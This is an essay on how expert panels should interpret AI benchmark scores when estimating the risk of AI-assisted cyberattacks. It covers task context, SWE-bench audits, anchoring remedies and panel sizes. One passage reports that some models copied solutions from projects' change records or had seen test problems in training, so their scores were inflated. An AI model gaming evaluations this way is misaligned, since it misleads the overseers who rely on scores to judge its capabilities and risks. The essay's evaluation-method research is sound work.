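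Experts need to know what the test leaves out. Expert 1 thought that a model able to solve "Network Tools" could be very good at finding unknown weaknesses, but that it wouldn't help the gang hide from the company's detection systems. The expert also noted that the program in the puzzle was a "toy" written for a competition, so the skill might not extend to more complex software. The Frontier Model Forum describes two more differences between such tests and real attacks. The testers tell the model exactly what to find, and even the more realistic simulated networks have no defenders. If the organiser lists these differences, the panel doesn't have to notice them in seven and a half minutes.

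The Forum advises against basing a decision on a single test, and Murray and colleagues recommend combining methods whose weaknesses are independent. A second set of puzzles would add less than it seems to, because it would probably share the first set's weaknesses, such as a clear goal and no penalty for failing. An uplift trial such as the laboratory study has different weaknesses, and it directly measures whether good answers help people in practice.

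### When the test itself is broken

All of this assumes that the tasks work, and OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench in 2026 show that this assumption can be badly wrong. In SWE-bench, a model must fix a problem or add a feature in real software, and automatic tests determine whether it has succeeded. The audits also matter for risk assessment, because the Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench Verified, a curated version, among the benchmarks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite for cybersecurity.

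According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems for the benchmark, and 500 were kept. OpenAI later audited 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. We can't apply that percentage to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI had selected difficult problems, but even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the benchmark was faulty.

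Faults of this kind make a model look worse than it is. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which makes them look better than they are. An expert who hears only that the benchmark is flawed doesn't know whether to adjust the score up or down.

OpenAI had encouraged people to switch to a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too and found roughly 30% of it broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, which describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

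If 30% of the public tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, worth at least 10 points. It may have guessed what the tests wanted, or it may have seen the answer. The Decoder also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Depending on how many broken tasks the model passed, its pass rate on the sound ones could be anything from 72% to 100%:

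- if it passed every broken task: (80.3 − 30) / 70 ≈ 72%
- if it passed as few as possible: 70 / 70 = 100%

An organiser who knows which tasks are faulty should remove them and recalculate the score before the panel sees it. If that isn't possible, a range like this one is more useful than a warning, which leaves each expert to invent a correction.

Leaked answers are harder to correct for, but testers can check for them by changing the task. Bean and colleagues mention that models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind as those in a popular set of school mathematics problems. Testers could do the same check on "Unbreakable" with little work, by changing which characters the filter blocks. Suppose a model with a transferable skill would solve the changed puzzle 90% of the time, and a model that had memorised the solution would solve it 20% of the time. For an expert who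 starts with a 0.5 probability of transfer, success raises it to 0.82 and failure lowers it to 0.11. With the earlier success rates of 60% and 27%, the expert's risk estimate is then 54% after a success or 31% after a failure.

### One result on one page

The sheet below describes a result on "Unbreakable". The facts about the puzzle are real, and those about the model and its tests are invented.

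| Entry | What the panel reads | Does it bear on transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To judge whether the model helps a moderately skilled gang create and install malware at a large company | No, it defines the real task |
| Task | Read a file through a Python program that blocks many characters and words | Yes |
| How typical it is | One of five tasks chosen from 40, partly for their relevance to malware | Yes |
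| Result | Solved in 19 of 20 attempts | Partly: one lucky success would be weaker evidence of skill |
| Human comparison | 123 minutes for the fastest competing team; no figure for a typical professional | Partly: it indicates difficulty, not relevance |
| Tools | A terminal and Python; no hints and no internet | Yes, if the gang's set-up would differ |
| Safeguards | Off; the model refused nothing | No, the scenario assumes full access |
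| Leaks and faults | Two reviewers found no fault; the model also solved a version with a different filter | Yes |
| Not tested | Hiding from detection, installing malware, working across several machines | Yes |
| Differences from an attack | A stated goal, no defenders and no penalty for a failed attempt | Yes |
| Independent evidence | No trial yet with people at the gang's level | Yes |

The scenario, with its deadline, defences and gang, belongs on a separate page, because it stays the same for every benchmark result.

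Most of the table entries that help an expert judge transfer are written descriptions, and the most prominent numbers help only partly. A typical presentation of a benchmark result gives the numbers but omits the descriptions. An expert who had only "19 of 20" and "123 minutes" would have to guess the answers in most of the other rows.

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these entries makes experts' risk estimates more accurate. The evidence is strongest for tools, leaks and faults, but it only establishes that they change scores. Hiding them from a panel would be hard to defend, though the panel might still correct for them badly. Independent evidence can change experts' minds, as it did when forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial, but there is no true value for outbreak risk to compare their new estimates with. Sample tasks, human comparisons and lists of what a test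 leaves out are only recommended. Murray and colleagues believe that a better-defined problem and more time to study it would improve estimates, but they didn't test this. STREAM is based on consultation and on the shortcomings its developers had seen in published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard, partly to find changes that would help readers understand the results, but it didn't test whether readers who get the extra detail make better judgements.

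### The case for telling them less

More information about a benchmark probably wouldn't always make experts' judgments more accurate. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Oskamp (1965) gave 32 psychologists and psychology students a case history in four instalments and asked them the same multiple-choice questions about the man after each one. Their accuracy barely changed, from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Slovic (1973) studied eight people who predicted horse races professionally or as serious amateurs. As the number of facts they had about each horse rose from 5 to 40, they became more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

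A longer sheet could lead a panel's experts to narrow their ranges without improving their best guesses, making the final estimate look more certain than it should. But Slovic's participants chose the facts themselves and received the ones they considered most useful first, so the facts added later were those they considered less useful. Oskamp's participants read more and more about a man's life, with no guarantee that it was relevant to the questions. Neither study shows that people gain nothing from learning that an answer had leaked.

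Irrelevant facts can also weaken the effect of relevant ones. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) called this the *dilution effect*. People who had one useful piece of information about a person made less extreme predictions when the researchers added useless details. If an expert learns that the model failed the changed version of "Unbreakable", the expert's probability of transfer should fall to 0.11 and the estimate to 31%. But if the same page also gives the model's release date, number of parameters and results in French, the expert may lower the probability only to 0.3 and answer 37%.

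Experts also tire when they have to absorb a lot of complex information, according to Falconer and colleagues, who suggest simplifying the task, dividing it up and using everyday language. They add that too much simplification can remove complexity that matters. The ransomware study used five tasks from each of two benchmarks. With an eleven-line sheet for each task, the panel would have had 110 entries to read before making the first of its 50 estimates. Many entries would be identical, since the tools and safeguards are usually the same throughout a benchmark. STREAM lets developers state such shared details once, and an organiser can do the same.

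The transfer formula suggests leaving out any other fact if no plausible version of it would change anyone's estimate by more than about 3 points. With success rates of 60% and 27%, this rules out facts that can't change the probability of transfer by at least 0.1, unless they change the success rates themselves. The panel doesn't need the number of parameters or the developer's name once it knows what the model did. Those details can go in an appendix for anyone who asks.

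The organiser shouldn't apply the rule alone, because someone already convinced that puzzles are good evidence will see little point in listing what the puzzles leave out. It would be better to ask two people who disagree about transfer, such as one expert from each of the pilot's groups, and to keep any fact that either thinks could change their mind.

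## How can an elicitation reduce anchoring and show how much remains?

A benchmark score on the information sheet can anchor experts' estimates even if the organiser chooses the other facts well. The organiser can reduce this effect by asking experts to record some judgements before they see the score and to explain others afterwards. The procedure below adds such questions to the IDEA protocol. Researchers have tested several parts of this procedure, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

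### A procedure in seven steps

| Step | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scenario | Experts who imagine different gangs or deadlines will disagree whatever the score is | The estimate covers a narrower case |
| 2. Take a private estimate before showing any score | It records what each expert would have said without the score | Experts may stick to it |
| 3. Show the result with its context | Experts can judge what the score measures | More reading, and more numbers to anchor on |
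| 4. Ask for the probability of transfer | It shows how each expert interprets the evidence | The question is unfamiliar, and the score can inflate this answer too |
| 5. Take a revised private estimate | The change since step 2 shows the score's effect before colleagues have had any influence | Another round of answers |
| 6. Discuss | Experts find misreadings and exchange reasons | One person's anchoring can spread |
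| 7. Take a final private estimate | Experts can change their minds, or not, without an audience | The answers are no longer independent |

In step 2, the organiser describes the model only in general terms, for instance that it can write and run code, and asks for the gang's chance of success. This question doesn't mention a score, so the organiser can easily follow Hemming and colleagues' advice to hold back background information until after a first estimate. The organiser can also describe the type of puzzle in the benchmark, without saying how the model did, and ask for the two success rates in the transfer formula.

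Suppose an expert answers 35% in step 2, and gives success rates of 60% if the skill transfers and 27% if it doesn't. Those answers imply a probability of transfer of about 0.24. After seeing the result, the expert raises that probability to 0.4, which by the formula justifies an estimate of 40.2%:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 27% = 40.2%

If the expert's revised estimate is 48%, the gap of nearly 8 points from 40.2% needs an explanation. The expert may have a good one, such as a belief that a model this capable would help more than the 60% figure reflects. The facilitator should ask for the expert's reasons before mentioning the 40.2%, which could easily become another anchor.

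A stricter version would ask experts in advance how much a given result would change their minds. Alhussain and Oakley (2017) avoid such questions in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances* because experts may not find hypothetical data credible, may respond differently to real data, and are unlikely to weigh either exactly as probability theory requires. Experts may also pay too little attention to sample size. An expert's advance answer is therefore useful to compare with the later one, but shouldn't replace it.

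The extra questions take time. Each expert in the ransomware study already gave 100 estimates over two rounds. Step 2 would add three questions for each of the study's ten factors, and step 4 would add one for each of the 50 pairings of a factor with a task, making 80 more answers in total. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper reports that a single risk model can already take experts up to a month of part-time work. An organiser could use the full procedure for the two or three factors that matter most and the ordinary protocol for the rest.

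Experts can also anchor on a colleague's estimate during the discussion. Murray and colleagues summarise the first answers by their median at this stage, which limits the influence of one extreme answer. To reduce anchoring further, experts could exchange reasons before they see any numbers. They should still share the numbers at some point, because in the Cybench pilot, Expert 6's first answer of 75% revealed a probable misunderstanding.

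### When the first answer becomes the anchor

Step 2 could replace one anchor with another. The geoscientists who hardly changed their interpretation of a reservoir after receiving new data had given a first answer too. Whitehead and Curtis also describe research that found no sign that experts interpreting seismic images reassessed their picture of the underground structure when given conflicting data. An expert who has written 35% may stick to it in the same way, and the benchmark will then seem less informative than it is.

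An organiser can check for this by having a random half of the experts skip step 2. Say the experts who gave a first estimate average 38% after seeing the score, and the others average 44%. The first estimate made a difference of 6 points, but we can't tell whether it stopped experts from learning from the score or protected them from being anchored by it. That depends on which average is closer to the truth, so this comparison works best on a question whose answer will become known.

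Even without such a check, the first estimate is probably worth collecting. If experts give an estimate only after seeing the score, nobody can tell how much the score influenced it.

### What the remedies have achieved

The easiest remedy is to warn people about anchoring, but this has not worked well in past studies. Shepperd and colleagues describe a study in which software developers read a guess of two months from someone who admitted having no experience with software projects and said the guess might be wrong. The guess still strongly affected the developers' estimates. Röseler and colleagues' replications also found no benefit from warning people in advance.

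Asking people to *consider the opposite* means having them think about why the anchor might be wrong. Shepperd and colleagues list this among the methods that reduce the bias somewhat but fall far short of removing it. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes a related experiment in which people gave an estimate, imagined that it was wrong, thought about why, and gave a second one. The average of their two estimates was more accurate than the average from people who simply answered twice.

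This would fit well into step 5. The facilitator could ask each expert to suppose that the model was no use to the gang, and to give the most likely reason. If anchoring works by bringing to mind facts that fit the score, the question should bring to mind some that don't. But asking only for reasons to doubt the danger will push the whole panel's estimates down, so the facilitator should also ask experts to suppose that the model helped much more than they expected.

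#### Bounds before a best guess

The IDEA protocol asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. Alhussain and Oakley suggest that asking for two bounds may reduce anchoring because nobody can start from two numbers at once. Most of the evidence for this format concerns overly narrow ranges rather than anchoring.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three small studies with specialists in public health and ecology. The experts gave a low value, a high value and a best guess, and then said how confident they were that the range contained the truth. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 points (95% interval 3.5 to 20.3). Two of the studies compared this format with one in which the organiser sets the confidence level,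 and experts were less overconfident when they rated their own confidence. The standardised difference was 0.61 (interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true advantage could be tiny or very large. Both formats asked for bounds, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of asking for them first.

Mandel and colleagues tested the order in three experiments with 550 members of an online panel. One group gave a best guess before the bounds and the other gave it afterwards. Giving the bounds first produced no significant gain in accuracy in eight of the nine tests, and the order did not affect how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The average error was 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points smaller with the bounds first in all three experiments, so there may be a small benefit. But the participants weren't experts, and nobody had shown them a misleading number. Bounds are still worth asking for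 because they show how unsure an expert is, but an organiser shouldn't rely on them to remove the influence of a score.

#### Training

The most encouraging result comes from Shepperd and colleagues' experiments with software developers. Some had just attended a workshop of two to three hours on cognitive biases, with examples and an exercise that gave them personal feedback. Among developers who saw the high anchor of 200 lines of code per hour, the median estimate was 100 without the workshop and 30 with it. For the low anchor of 1 line per hour, it was 10 either way. The anchoring index therefore fell from about 0.45 to 0.10. (They also report a standardised effect of 0.72, which can look like the anchoring that was left. It is the size of the workshop's own effect.)

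The evidence for the workshop is weaker than it seems, partly because Shepperd and colleagues randomly assigned the anchors but not the workshop. The developers without training came mostly from an earlier series of experiments, and some countries had only trained or only untrained participants. The researchers left out three countries with unusual productivity estimates, but other differences between the groups could remain. The workshop also covered over-optimism, so trained developers may have lowered their estimates because they had just heard that people overrate themselves. A similar workshop for a risk panel might lower every estimate, which would look as if it had reduced anchoring on high scores even if the new estimates were too low. The test immediately followed the workshop, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

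Other attempts at training have done worse. Shepperd and colleagues cite one study that found a modest benefit from a single session, one that found no benefit from teaching medical staff and students about biases, and one in the oil and gas industry in which training reduced overconfidence but not anchoring. An hour of training is short compared with a month of estimates, and it may be most useful for explaining why the panel has to answer so many similar questions.

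#### Evidence dossiers

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is another widely used protocol. Its organisers prepare an *evidence dossier*, a written summary of the relevant data, so that everybody starts from the same information. A dossier could reduce anchoring on a single score by placing it among other evidence, such as uplift trials and records of real attacks, but no published study seems to have measured whether it does. For a benchmark study, the organiser would have to split the dossier and withhold everything about the model's results until step 3.

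### Measuring what remains

Since none of these remedies is reliable, the organiser should assume that some anchoring is left and try to measure it.

If the panel judges several tasks, each expert can see them in a different random order. With five tasks, five orders are enough to put every task in every position once. Comparing the estimates for the same task in different positions would reveal the upward drift that some participants in the Cybench pilot noticed in their own estimates. Varying the order makes the work harder, because an expert who starts with the hardest task has nothing to compare it with.

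Measuring anchoring on the score itself requires two groups who have the same evidence but see different numbers first. The invented model described earlier solved 18 of 50 puzzles reliably and 30 at least once. Everyone could receive the same full table of results, under the headline "36% solved reliably" for one group and "60% solved at least once" for the other. Both figures are true and appear in the table, so the groups should give the same estimates on average. If the second group's estimates average 5 points higher, the headline has caused the difference. The headlines differ by 24 points, so the index is 5/24, or about 0.2.

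A third group could see no result. Comparing it with the others shows the result's total effect, including both evidence and anchoring. The third group should still give two estimates, with time to think in between, because some people revise an answer just because they are asked again.

These comparisons show how far a number moves people's estimates, but not whether it makes them more accurate. Testing accuracy requires some questions whose answers will become known, such as what share of novices will complete a simulated attack with a model's help. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions in advance for uplift studies in cybersecurity. They also consider checking their estimates against data on real attacks, but AI models and attack trends are changing at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of ability. An organiser needs a fair number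 of questions with checkable answers, because people who guess high after seeing high scores will look well informed on any single question where the true answer happens to be high.

### How many experts this takes

To detect a difference δ between two groups whose answers have a standard deviation of σ, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%. The 0.84 corresponds to a *power* of 80%, which means that the study would detect a real difference of that size four times in five. For a difference of 5 points and a standard deviation of 12:

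n = 2 × 7.85 × 144 / 25 ≈ 90.4

So each group needs 91 people, or 182 in total, assuming a standard deviation of 12 points. In the pilot, the standard deviation of the five revised estimates ranged from about 1 point for the easiest task to nearly 19 for the hardest. At 18.5 points, each group would need about 215 people.

The published panels had seven to nine experts. If an organiser splits eight people into two groups of four, the study has only about a 9% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. For an 80% chance, the difference would have to be about 24 points, and even that figure is optimistic for such small groups. Finding no significant anchoring in a panel this size is therefore almost no evidence that anchoring was absent. Larger panels are hard to recruit. At the ransomware study's acceptance rate, getting 182 participants would take nearly 900 invitations.

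Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer people. If the two headlines had an anchoring index of 0.36, as the wheel of fortune did, the groups would differ by 8.6 points and 31 people in each would be enough. An organiser can therefore recruit far fewer people by choosing true headlines whose figures are far apart.

#### Asking the same people twice

In a *paired design*, each expert answers under both headlines, so differences between experts no longer matter. If the standard deviation of the differences is 6 points, the calculation is:

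n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 36 / 25 ≈ 11.3

Twelve experts would be enough if each gave an estimate under both headlines, or about 14 with a correction for small samples. But an expert who wrote 40% under the first headline will remember it and may write 40% again to be consistent. The study would then show little anchoring even if the first headline had caused a lot. Giving half the panel the headlines in the opposite order would balance this carry-over between the two versions but wouldn't remove it.

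With a small panel, it might be better to vary the headline between questions. Each expert answers ten different questions, five with a high headline and five with a low one, and half the panel gets the headlines the other way round. If the answers still have a standard deviation of 8 points after allowing for differences between experts and between questions, the difference between an expert's two averages has a standard deviation of 8 × √(2/5), or about 5.1 points. The formula then gives nine experts (about 11 with the correction), which is close to the size of a real panel. However, the result would be an average over ten questions, and each question would need its own benchmark result, because experts who saw one model's results under both headlines would soon notice.

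### Substitutes for a large panel

Researchers in other fields also rarely test elicitation methods properly. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods for turning expert knowledge into the starting assumptions of statistical models. It describes evaluating these methods as extremely difficult and costly because it requires recruiting enough high-level experts to outweigh the differences between individuals, for work that is complex and unfamiliar to them.

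Generalists are easier to recruit than experts, so an organiser could ask, say, 182 programmers for estimates to test whether a headline of 60% leads to higher answers than one of 36%. Experts may be anchored to a similar degree. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students about the IT industry and the students' university, and found the two groups about equally overconfident. That study measured overconfidence rather than anchoring, though, and programmers who know little about malware may rely on the headline because they have nothing else to go on. Their answers could show which formats are likely to cause anchoring, but it would be wrong to subtract their average bias from the experts' estimates.

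Several organisers could also pool their panels, and 21 panels of nine would be enough to reach 182 people. Each panel would have to randomly assign the same headlines, ask the same question and keep the estimates its members made before the discussion. Estimates made afterwards would add much less information, because panel members influence each other.

A language model simulating experts can answer thousands of times in an afternoon. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts' estimates of uplift differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between Cybench and BountyBench, for models with known results on both. This may show consistency, but the language model may also have given little weight to either benchmark and stayed near the baseline. The prompt included several remedies, such as a reminder that the language model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction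 to criticise its first estimate. An organiser could remove these one at a time to see which matter. The results would help the organiser choose what to test on people, but repeated runs of one language model can't replace answers from many experts.

### May an organiser show false scores?

The clearest test would use invented scores, because no real evidence could explain a shift towards them. The researchers who loaded the dice in the sentencing experiments did something similar, but their shoplifter was fictional, whereas a risk panel's estimates may reach a developer or a regulator. An organiser who gave experts a false score would have to discard every answer it might have influenced, including those given after the correction, since a number can keep influencing people after they learn that it was wrong. There are also few suitable experts, and those who felt tricked might not take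 part again.

Codes of research ethics commonly allow deception only when no honest design could answer the question, and require researchers to explain the deception to participants afterwards. The first condition is hard to meet here because honest designs exist.

As a compromise, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert a scenario with 12 probabilities and warned that some might be false. They had altered three, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least in cybersecurity. But when they changed the probability for running malicious code from 50% to 85%, the expert called the numbers "probably a little high" and suggested about 60%. The expert may have thought 60% was right regardless, or the false figure may have raised the estimate by 10 points. Nobody reviewed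 the unaltered version for comparison, and a warning probably makes people more suspicious than usual. A malware expert would also find it much harder to spot a false benchmark score than a false estimate about malware.

An organiser can use any scores without deceiving experts by telling them the scores are hypothetical, but the experts may not respond as they would to real ones. Showing two groups the same real results under different headlines avoids the need for invented scores. This can still mislead experts if the organiser leaves out some of the results, so both groups need the full table from the start. The organiser should tell everyone beforehand that the layout will vary, and show them both headlines before the discussion so that their final estimates don't depend on which one they saw first.
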